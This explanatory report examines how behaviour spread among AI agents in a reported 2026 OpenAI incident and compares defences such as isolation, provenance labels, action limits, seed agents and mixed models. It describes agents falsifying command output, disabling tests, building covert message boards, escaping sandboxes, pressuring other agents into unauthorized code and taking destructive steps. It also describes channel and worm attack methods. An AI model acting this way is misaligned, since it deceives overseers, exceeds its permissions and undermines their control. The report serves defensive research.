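### Evidence that separates the two

The times of events can rule out some routes of contagion, since an agent can't copy a post that doesn't exist yet. METR found that at least three agents had falsified the output of their own commands somewhat before another agent posted the version that became popular. If the times are right, those three can't have learned the trick from that post. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent's tools showed the time. When they hid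 known times and estimated them again, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes. But the worst estimate was about nine hours off, and the test overrepresented stretches with many known times. One falsified output was estimated to predate the board, which the investigators think was an error.

Simultaneous events usually point to an outside cause, because agents need time to read something and act on it. For example, many of the board's agents that stopped together early on July 12 came from two batches that had started at different times, which fits the investigators' suspicion that an outside process ended the runs.

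Records of who read what are more informative. METR had a model pick out the most important messages each agent wrote and read from the transcripts, counting a message as read only if the agent did something with it. The model also scored each reading from 1 to 5 by how much it changed the reader's behavior. This comes close to measuring adoption, but the scores are one model's judgment, and the transcripts can't show what the agent would have done without the message.

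An agent's reasoning just before it reads a message can help distinguish contagion from a common cause. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that wanted to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's system but paused after reasoning that its instructions covered only the test target. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI cites this as an example of how agents could be manipulated through goals passed on by other agents. The first agent's hesitation was recorded before it received the message pressing it to continue.

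Shared details, especially shared errors, can also reveal contagion. Scholars use them to work out which manuscript a medieval scribe copied, since two scribes are unlikely to make the same odd mistake independently. A shared detail is stronger evidence the less likely an agent is to produce it alone. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an agent read a note recommending that it disable a test and use an arbitrary file name. If 90% of agents that read the note disable the test, and 30% would do so anyway, seeing the agent disable the test triples the odds that it read the note, which raises the chance to 75%. If 90% of readers use the file name, and one agent in 1,000 would choose it without the note, finding that name multiplies the odds by 900, which by itself raises the chance from 50% to about 99.9%.

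Copies of one model make this harder, because they tend to make the same mistakes and choose the same names. The 2026 incidents offer several similarities that prove little:

- Agents on OpenAI's package store began their messages with "zz", and agents on the German wiki gave backup pages names beginning with "ZZZ". Each place had its own reason. The store's listing was in reverse alphabetical order, so "zz" put a message near the top, while the wiki's moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order.
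- Both groups used the word "swarm" for themselves. On the wiki, it appeared in three posts, according to *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*. A model can easily choose this word without having seen another agent use it.
- Many agents on the package store wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts. The belief passed between agents, but some had also read the paper that it came from. A shared error is weak evidence of copying when the agents could have taken it from the same source.

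Researchers can measure how distinctive a detail is by giving many fresh instances the same task, with nothing from other agents in their contexts, and counting how often the detail appears.

Planting a seed goes further, because the researcher decides what appears and when. Wu and colleagues tested the channel itself this way. They put three freshly generated markers in one software container, and all three arrived intact in a second container meant for a separate task. The markers were new, so the second container couldn't have had them already. Attempts to read from the second container failed before they sent anything and after they cut off its network connection. The same kind of attempt also failed in another testing system, which gave each task its own network. No model took part, so the test shows only that text can pass between the containers. To learn whether agents adopt a behavior,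 researchers would need to plant one in the same way.

### A trial with connected and isolated agents

Random assignment guards against factors that investigators haven't thought of. In a hypothetical trial, researchers randomly split 200 instances of one model, all given the same kind of task, into two equal groups. Agents in one group can read and write a shared notes file, while those in the other have the same tools but each start with their own empty file. In the connected group, 60 of the 100 agents take a shortcut, compared with 12 of the 100 in the isolated group.

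Random assignment gives both groups about the same mixture of tasks, luck and inclinations, and all the agents have the same weights. The rate in the isolated group, about 12 in 100, is therefore what common causes produce without contact. The remaining 48 in 100 among the connected agents are due to the connection. We can't identify which agents those are, since an agent that read about the shortcut might also have thought of it alone.

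A standard calculation puts the difference at 48 points, give or take about 12. But it treats the 100 connected agents as independent, when they all read the same file and a single early note could have influenced all of them. A better design would divide the connected agents into ten groups of ten, each with its own file. If the number of shortcuts varied by about three between groups, the margin of error would be about 20 points. The difference would still be clear, and the result would no longer depend on how one file happened to develop.

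A shared file might also lead agents to take the shortcut for reasons other than contagion. They might learn from it that their tasks are impossible, or use up their time reading notes, and then take the shortcut without having seen anyone else do it. To test for this, researchers could give a third group a shared file in which every mention of the shortcut is replaced with an honest report of a failed attempt. If only about 12 agents in that group took the shortcut, the mentions would be the cause. If about 60 did, the agents would be responding to something else in the file.

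Nobody has run such a trial on the behavior seen in July, and METR's investigators had no isolated group for comparison.

### Two message boards and two kinds of mailbox

The agents on OpenAI's package store seem to have invented their message board twice in one day. By 17:00 UTC on July 8, some were leaving messages through one feature of the store. About six hours later, the founder of the main board, unaware of those messages, started using another feature.

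The two boards had several common causes, including the same store, the same impossible tasks and a model that had learned during training to improvise channels. According to METR, several OpenAI researchers said that these models had tended to set up such boards since at least May. Incidents at other companies have also involved improvised boards, so the idea doesn't seem to depend on one model's weights. Agents on both boards also discussed the same way to work out a flag and cited the ExploitGym paper. They could have taken the method from the paper independently. The investigators can't say whether it passed from one board to the other because they don't know when the messages on the first board appeared.

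Other agents had found the founder's message and worked out how to post their own. When their replies arrived, the founder wrongly reasoned that many agents had discovered messaging at the same moment. An investigator who relied on the founder's account would have mistaken contagion for a common cause.

Personal mailboxes, where others could leave messages for one agent, give a clearer trace because the investigators could follow both the posts and the reasoning behind them.

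| Time (UTC) | What happened | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|
| July 9, 21:13 | An agent creates a "mailbox" and announces it, but nobody ever writes in it | Invention |
| July 10, about 02:00 | A second agent creates an "inbox" after reasoning that this would be a new convention | Second invention |
| July 10, about 07:00 | An agent that was probably working on the same task writes to that inbox, and by July 11 it has its own | Probably copying |
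| July 10, about 10:00 | Another agent creates an inbox | Unclear |
| Seven minutes later | An agent looks inside the newest inbox, reasons that it will use this new convention, and creates its own | Copying |

The board's main list had become too long for the first two agents to read comfortably, and that common cause is enough to explain why both thought of mailboxes. The second agent could have seen the first one's mailbox in the list, but its reasoning suggests that it hadn't, and it used a different word. In the last row, the transcript shows the agent reading a particular inbox, stating that it will follow the pattern and then doing so. METR calls this the earliest clear case of copying that its search found. That inbox eventually collected 124 entries, and by the end of July 13, agents had sent 19,504 messages that used mailboxes.

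The convention spread to other agents, but the investigators describe the origins of only a few mailboxes, so it is often unclear which agents copied the idea and which thought of it themselves. For instance, the agent that coordinated part of the attack on July 11 used the word "mailbox", as the failed first attempt had. It might have copied another agent or chosen an obvious word.

### How the agents found the German wiki

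The agents that filled DseWiki with answers had separate tasks and were only supposed to read the web, yet thousands of posts under different names ended up on one nearly abandoned site. This convergence has several possible causes, which would leave different traces. Wu and colleagues point out that the agents could have converged on the site through an unrecognized channel between sessions, but also through common task inputs, independent discovery or information already on the public web. Willison suggests that reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful runs, encoded the site in the model's weights.

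| Explanation | How an agent gets to the wiki | Trace that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission | It reads the address in text left by another agent | The address appears in that text before the agent's first visit |
| Training | The model has learned the address | Fresh instances without web access name the site, but instances of earlier versions don't |
| Independent search | It looks for sites that it can write to | Searches and attempts on other sites come before the first visit |
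| Shared task material | The task contains the address or a link to it | The address appears in the task itself |

The best public evidence suggests that the agents found the wiki independently, at least at the start. Willison explains that the old program that seems to run the wiki accepts edits through the same kind of request that normally fetches a page. An agent with read-only access can therefore still write there, and he thinks the agents knew this and looked for such sites. The researchers who found the posts had asked Kimi K3, a model from a different company, what kinds of software might allow this. Its answer included early wikis, and when they asked for examples, it listed this program second among the wikis. So a model can think of this software without having seen OpenAI's agents use it, although Kimi was asked directly and the researchers report only this exchange.

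The agents also made test edits on a different wiki before they turned to DseWiki, and volunteers later found likely traces of them on many other sites. Cormac Slade Byrd, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2026) that the agents had tried a variety of venues and approaches. Agents that already knew one address would have had less reason to try so many sites.

However, independent search doesn't easily explain why nearly all the posts the researchers collected were on DseWiki, when agents could have chosen other wikis that run the same program. Transmission and training both explain this better. If some agents found the site by searching and then did well on their tasks, training would have rewarded the steps that took them there, and later instances might have gone straight to it. That would also fit the sudden jump in edits on June 16, but the jump could equally have come from OpenAI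 launching more agents, as it did on the July board.

Similarities between the posts don't help distinguish these explanations. For instance, many agents chose names that referred to OpenAI, but instances of one model would probably do so whether or not they had read each other's posts. The wiki recorded what agents wrote, but not what they had read or how they reasoned before their first visit. OpenAI could look for the address in the transcripts and ask fresh instances of successive versions of the model where they would leave a note. It hasn't published the results of either check.

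### What isolation would change

Isolating agents prevents only the behavior they would have picked up from each other. In the invented trial, isolation reduces shortcuts from 60 to 12. If 57 of the isolated agents had taken the shortcut, isolation would have prevented only three, and the company would need to change the prompt, the tasks or the training to prevent the rest. The remaining shortcuts might also be harder to notice, because they would no longer appear together in a shared file.

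OpenAI unintentionally ran a rough version of this test when it erased the first board in early July. Agents in the restarted evaluation were leaving messages again within about a day, so the habit did not depend on the erased text. The test was rough because agents might have kept notes elsewhere, and because OpenAI reused the same kinds of impossible task.

Contagion can also become a common cause. OpenAI found that unauthorized communication often began when one agent left a note or file in an outside system, usually as a memory aid for itself, and other agents noticed it and realized they could use the same place to work together. During training, runs that benefited from this could earn higher rewards, which changed the weights of every later copy. Isolating the agents in May might have kept them from learning the habit. By July, isolation would still have stopped them from sharing credentials,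 but each copy would probably have kept looking for a way to reach the others.

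## Limiting spread by isolation, provenance labels and model diversity

Isolating agents from one another prevents exposure, because text that never enters an agent's context can't change what the agent does. Labels that identify a text's source are meant to keep agents from adopting harmful behavior after exposure, as is training agents to resist what they read. Using a mixture of models might keep a single text from influencing every agent. Each measure has drawbacks, and researchers have tested few of them on whole groups of agents.

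### Contexts, workspaces, networks and resets

An agent can be isolated in some ways but not others. A fresh context excludes what earlier sessions read or wrote in their conversations. A separate workspace gives each agent its own folder, so it doesn't find another agent's files. A separate network stops programs in one sandbox from contacting programs in another. A reset returns any of these to a clean state, after every task or when staff suspect a problem.

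In the web shop, every agent had a fresh context, but the bad advice still spread because the shared notes file was outside that context. A reset therefore has to clear wherever the carrier is stored and block the route agents used to write it there, or they can write it again.

OpenAI's reset of its package store in early July cleared the messages but left agents a way to write new ones. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, engineers had blocked the flaw that gave agents administrator rights and removed a shared set of credentials. But agents could still create folders in the store without logging in and write messages in the folder names. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight on July 8, about 16 hours before the first message appeared on a new board.

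The outage repair erased the board as a side effect. OpenAI says the leaders handling the repair did not know the board existed, although on-call staff had already found it through the June alert.

### An audit of 14 test set-ups

Wu and colleagues looked for such routes in public software for testing agents. They examined 14 set-ups from 15 code repositories, covering coding, command-line, browser, desktop, phone and business tasks. They read the default settings and published launch instructions, and ran five small experiments on specific channels.

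The containers that passed the three markers belonged to mini-SWE-agent, a program for running coding agents. It gives each task its own container but not its own network, so Docker, the software that runs the containers, connects them all to one default network. The two containers shared no folder. Setting the second container's network to "none" blocked the transfer but still let that container run commands locally.

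| Test set-up | What separates the runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | Separate containers on one default network | All three markers crossed |
| Harbor | A separate network for each run | The sender could read its own marker, but the other container could not |
| Inspect | Its templates switch networking off | Confirmed in the source code |
| WebArena, run through BrowserGym | Separate browser sessions on the same websites and accounts | A possible channel, found in the source code |
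| SWE-bench Pro scoring | Separate result files in a shared workspace | One attempt could overwrite another's files |
| τ-bench retail | Fresh data for each run | Two loads produced independent data |

WebArena shows how agents can share an environment even when their browsers are separate. Every new browser session starts empty, but all sessions use the same website database, so an order or comment that one agent leaves there can be visible to the next. Running the tasks at different times reduces interference but doesn't remove this route between agents.

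The audit doesn't estimate how often agents use such channels. The researchers gave the receiving container the sender's address, which an agent would have had to find for itself. The results also apply only to particular configurations, because the same benchmark is run on hosting services with different networks. Wu and colleagues suggest that operators repeat the marker test on their own systems, both between simultaneous runs and between successive ones. The test takes little effort and would reveal channels missing from a list of approved connections.

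### What OpenAI changed after July 2026

The July agents got out through a shared service, so OpenAI is now planning on the basis that any single sandbox or service may fail. High-risk code must now run in virtual machines, which imitate a whole computer and share less with the machine underneath than containers do. Two independent sets of network controls restrict this code, one at the sandbox and one around the wider cluster. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services that agents can still reach.

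OpenAI also now requires another model to check the reasoning and actions of agents at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol in all training and testing that involves tools. Severe alerts page staff at any hour. If the staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In June, the on-call responders had let the run continue. OpenAI is developing a way to stop all evaluations of a given type at once.

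OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But it improved its monitoring methods with hindsight from that incident, so the monitors may do less well on unfamiliar behavior.

Virtualization Review's *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach, Adds New Safeguards* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the activity it covers, though this varies widely between workloads. The changes also delayed research. OpenAI paused some training and moved staff to security and safety work, and its largest planned training run was still on hold on August 26. The company is also rewriting its main safety document, the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

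Most of these changes aim to keep agents away from outside systems. Two agents might still be able to pass text to each other through some remaining service, and a marker test between two of the new sandboxes would help determine whether they can.

### What isolated agents lose

Isolation blocks useful discoveries as well as harmful ones. Suppose a company runs 1,200 agents, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a harmful shortcut and the same chance of finding a real improvement. If all the agents share one notes file, there is a 70% chance that at least one of them finds the shortcut and exposes the rest to it. If the company splits them into groups of ten with separate files, the chance that any given group contains the shortcut is 1%. The same figures apply to the improvement, so it reaches about 12 agents on average instead of about 840.

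According to Wu and colleagues' summary, *Multi-Agent Security Tax* found that defenses that reduce the spread of malicious instructions can also impair collaboration. How much they impair it depends on the task. Agents solving separate test problems should gain nothing legitimate from one another, so isolating them does little harm, but agents maintaining the same web shop need to know what the others have changed.

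### Marking text by source

When agents have to read one another's text, a provenance label might make them less likely to act on that text. An agent that knows a line came from another agent could treat it as a claim to check, and follow instructions only from the user and the developer.

Lee and Tiwari tested a simple provenance label that they call LLM Tagging. Software puts the writing agent's name in front of each reply before the next agent reads it. By itself, this lowered the success of their self-copying attack by only 5%, so labeling a text's source doesn't necessarily stop a model from following it.

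They then combined tagging with other defenses:

- Marking inserts a special symbol into text from agents to set it apart from the user's. It stopped every attack until the researchers rewrote the planted text to neutralize the symbol, after which 76% of attacks succeeded. Marking and tagging together stopped all of them.
- Telling agents never to modify the user's instructions left 3% of attacks successful when combined with tagging.
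- Repeating the user's instructions around each agent's reply allowed nearly all attacks by itself and 16% with tagging.

A tag identifies the source but gives no rule for handling it, which may be why tagging needed a second defense. The researchers wrote their attacks by hand and tested only GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. They expect automatically generated attacks could get past tagging. Marking alone stopped every attack at first, but only about a quarter after one rewrite of the attacks, so marking combined with tagging may not keep stopping every attack either.

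These rates also can't be used as the adoption probability in an epidemic model, because an attack counted as successful only if it compromised the whole system. Suppose an attack succeeds only if three agents in a row independently comply. A 3% success rate would then mean that each agent complied 31% of the time, since 0.31³ is about 0.03. With four readers for each infected agent, a 31% compliance rate would still be enough for the text to spread.

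Newer experiments also suggest caution. In the study of role confusion, style influenced models more than tags did, and in the AgentWorm tests, a rule to treat outside content as data helped only modestly. Labels can also make models more likely to accept a text, since models gave in more often to arguments labeled as their own. Labels therefore have to come from software that agents can't alter, or a planted text could include a false one.

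A valid signature, like those that agents on OpenAI's message board adopted, shows which agent wrote a message but not what that agent had read beforehand. In the web shop, agent B's advice to disable tests would pass any identity check, because B really wrote it. Wu and colleagues note that authentication in general has this limit, because a recognized sender may itself be affected. They suggest that labels also record how much to trust a text and distinguish observations from instructions.

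### Keeping untrusted text from authorizing actions

Zha and Wang go further and track what each writer had read. Their defense, RTW-A, works outside the model:

1. The software treats messages from strangers, web pages and downloaded files as untrusted.
2. Once an agent reads untrusted text, the software marks the agent's context as contaminated, along with everything the agent writes afterwards.
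3. If a marked file is about to load into the context of an agent that can take high-risk actions, the software refuses to load it.
4. If an agent has to read outside text directly, such as a new message, the software allows this but then blocks high-risk actions, including running commands, changing files that load automatically and messaging other agents.

Only a check outside the model can remove a mark, so planted text can't get its mark removed by persuading an agent that it is safe. Ordinary programs may still inspect a blocked file and return a limited result, such as whether its format is valid. Entries in long-term memory must fit a fixed format, which keeps out free-form summaries.

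Under the rule for files, an agent may load a file any number of times until contaminated text is written to it, but never afterward. Further contaminated writes are allowed. If R is a load and W is a contaminated write, RRWW is allowed and RWR is not. Zha and Wang prove that a worm can't keep spreading through files if this rule is combined with the limits on high-risk actions. The proof assumes that the software detects every load and that marks follow text wherever it goes. An improvised channel like the folder names in OpenAI's store would break that assumption unless the software also treated every folder listing as untrusted.

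Zha and Wang say that ordinary work continued while RTW-A was blocking their attacks, but they have not yet published how much the checks slow agents down. The rules could also be restrictive, because an assistant that reads outside messages and acts on them would often need someone to approve the action.

RTW-A would also miss the accident in the web shop. Agent A read nothing untrusted before writing its note, so the software would leave the note unmarked and load it for B. To catch the accident, the software would have to mark everything that any agent writes as untrusted, and shared notes would then lose most of their value.

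Checking the action itself would cover both accidents and attacks. Wu and colleagues argue that an agent's history can carry facts and plans but can't grant permission. Before an agent changes anything important, it should confirm that the current user and policy allow that change to that target. In the web shop, disabling a test would need approval regardless of what the notes recommended. CaMeL, a design that Wu and colleagues cite, applies a related idea. It takes the steps of a task from the user's request, so text the agent reads along the way can supply values but can't add steps.

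OpenAI's coding product already has a version of this, in which a second model reviews actions that need extra permissions, then blocks them or asks the user. OpenAI reports that in preliminary tests on records of the July incident, the reviewing model flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. The evaluation that led to the attack had not used this review.

### Training agents to resist, and to persuade

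Developers can also make agents less likely to adopt what they read. OpenAI is training its models to distrust unauthorized instructions and to stay within their task when other agents try to persuade them otherwise. It also rewards them for stopping when a task is impossible. Harmful behavior should then start less often, because many of July's agents had no honest way to succeed.

Prompts can help too. In OpenAI's own preliminary test, running its models with the instructions and software that customers get could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym to less than a hundredth of its earlier level. The test measured how often agents attacked, not how they responded to other agents' messages. Another prompt-based method is to remind models of their own traits, as in the experiment with competitive games.

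Helpful content spreads between agents through the same channels as harmful content, so some researchers have tried to spread remedies. Cowpox, a defense against infectious images like Agent Smith's, circulates a "cure" that makes agents resistant before exposure and helps infected ones recover. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tried to spread cooperation in a similar way. Two teams of five agents played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. In each round, the members of a team spoke in turn and then voted on whether to cooperate with the other team or betray it.

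The researchers trained Qwen3-14B on arguments for cooperating generated by a larger model, Kimi-K2. They call the trained model a seed agent, here a source of good behavior. With one seed agent among four unmodified copies of Qwen3-14B, the team's cooperation rate rose from 24.8% to 62.2%. Training on general reasoning problems had no such effect.

Part of the increase came from the seed's own vote. When the seed could announce its vote but not argue for it, the team cooperated 38% of the time, so about 13 of the 37 points came without any argument and the other 24 depended on its arguments. Results also varied between stories built around the same game. In a separate set of five runs per condition, one seed raised cooperation from 38% to 80% in a story about sharing computer chips, but only from 32% to 36% in one about a trade war. In teams of ten, one seed raised cooperation to at least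 98% in both stories.

Some of the effect lasted after the seeds were removed. When the researchers replaced three seeds with unmodified agents, cooperation fell from 100% to 82.5%, still far above the original rate. But the replacements could see the previous round's outcome, so they may have been following the team's record without accepting the argument.

Seeds were much less effective when agents met in pairs. One simulated economy had 100 agents, some of them seeds and the rest neutral. Late in the simulation, 17.9% of trades between neutral agents succeeded with no seeds, 9.7% when a fifth of the agents were seeds, and 55.3% when half were. A company could place a few seeds on a shared message board, but it might need to retrain half its agents if they mostly talked in pairs.

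The method also worked in reverse. A seed trained to argue for betrayal and placed among unmodified Llama agents reduced their cooperation from 62% to 13%. An outsider who can add one agent to an open group could use the same technique.

Agents in games that reward cooperation may be easier to persuade than agents that want a way around an impossible task. According to OpenAI, only a few agents on the July board objected, and some of them took destructive steps to stop a transfer of private data, but the attack continued. A seed trained to argue for restraint might have done better than these objectors, but it would have had to persuade agents that already knew the attack was not allowed.

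### Mixing different models

Most of the evidence suggests that model diversity limits spread less than it did in the epidemic model with two families, where agents adopted text from their own family four times as often as text from the other. Adoption depends more on which model reads a text than on whether the same model wrote it, which seems to matter little.

In the experiments with wrong arguments, models were barely more likely to accept an argument from the same model than from a different one. Seed agents also influenced models from other companies. One trained Qwen agent raised cooperation among Llama agents from about 65% to 92%, although Mistral agents were harder to influence. Zha and Wang's worm also spread despite software differences.

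Models differ greatly in how often they adopt text they read, as the AgentWorm trials and the experiment on copied test shortcuts showed. Mixing models therefore helps mainly by replacing susceptible agents with resistant ones. Suppose one model adopts a text 80% of the time and another 20%, whoever wrote it, and each infected session has 1.5 readers. The reproduction number is 1.2 if all agents run on the first model, 0.75 if half run on each, and 0.3 if all run on the second.

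A company doesn't always know which model is more resistant, though, and the ranking can change with the text. Using several models reduces the risk of relying entirely on a vulnerable one. This should help most against text tuned to one model's internals, such as the numbers that carried an animal preference in *Thought Virus*. It should help less against plain advice, which almost any model can interpret.

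Using a mix of models also gives an attacker more of them to try. In the public hijacking competition, 0.5% of attempts succeeded against the most resistant model and 8.5% against the least. If a planted text reaches one agent running each of these models, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one agent obeys is about 9%. If both agents run the most resistant model, it's about 1%. When agents share credentials or private files, one compromised agent can be enough to leak them.

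Different models may be more useful for checking one another, depending on how often they make the same mistakes. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of harmful code changes. If their errors are independent, both miss the same change only 1% of the time. If the second also misses 60% of what the first missed, the rate is 6%, and the second reviewer adds little. Models from different companies share weaknesses, as the hijacking competition and the experiment with insecure C and C++ code showed. But neither study's headline results give the chance that two particular models fail on the same item, which a company would need to choose a pair.

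Using several different models may lower quality, since most teams would have to give some of the work to a model they consider second best. Handoffs between stronger and weaker coding models can also make the work worse. Each extra model needs its own tests and monitoring, because a warning that works on one may fail on another.

### How the measures compare

| Measure | Link it breaks | Evidence | Cost | Remaining gap |
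|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh contexts and resets | Exposure | OpenAI's reset erased a board, but agents rebuilt it within three days | Useful notes disappear too | Text stored elsewhere and habits learned in training |
| Separate networks and workspaces | Exposure | Blocked the markers in Wu and colleagues' test | Agents can't share discoveries | Shared websites, accounts and services |
| Monitoring and shutdown | Onward transmission | OpenAI's estimate of a warning more than a day ahead | Roughly 20% more computing for monitored work | Unfamiliar behavior and slow responses |
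| Provenance labels | Adoption | Tagging cut attacks by 5% alone, and stopped them all with marking | Little extra text | Accurately labeled text from affected agents |
| Limits on actions after untrusted reading | Adoption and onward transmission | RTW-A blocked all demonstrated attacks in one program | More approvals, unknown delay | Harmful ideas that start inside the group |
| Training and seed agents | Seed and adoption | One seed raised a team's cooperation from 24.8% to 62.2% | Training, and possibly many seeds | Agents trained to persuade others to do harm |
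| Mixed models | Adoption | Large differences between readers, small ones between writers | Possibly lower quality, more testing | Shared errors and the weakest member |

Measures that each block only some transmissions can together stop a behavior from spreading. If a shared note has a reproduction number of 3, halving the time it survives lowers that to 1.5, and the behavior can still spread. Halving the adoption rate as well lowers it to 0.75, and transmission eventually dies out. The two reductions multiply like this only if they are independent, which they may not be, since the notes that survive a quick clean-up may be the most convincing ones.

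Wu and colleagues propose comparing matched groups of agents that have better training, isolation, both or neither. They would measure the harm prevented, false alarms, the time it takes to contain a problem and the effect on legitimate cooperation.
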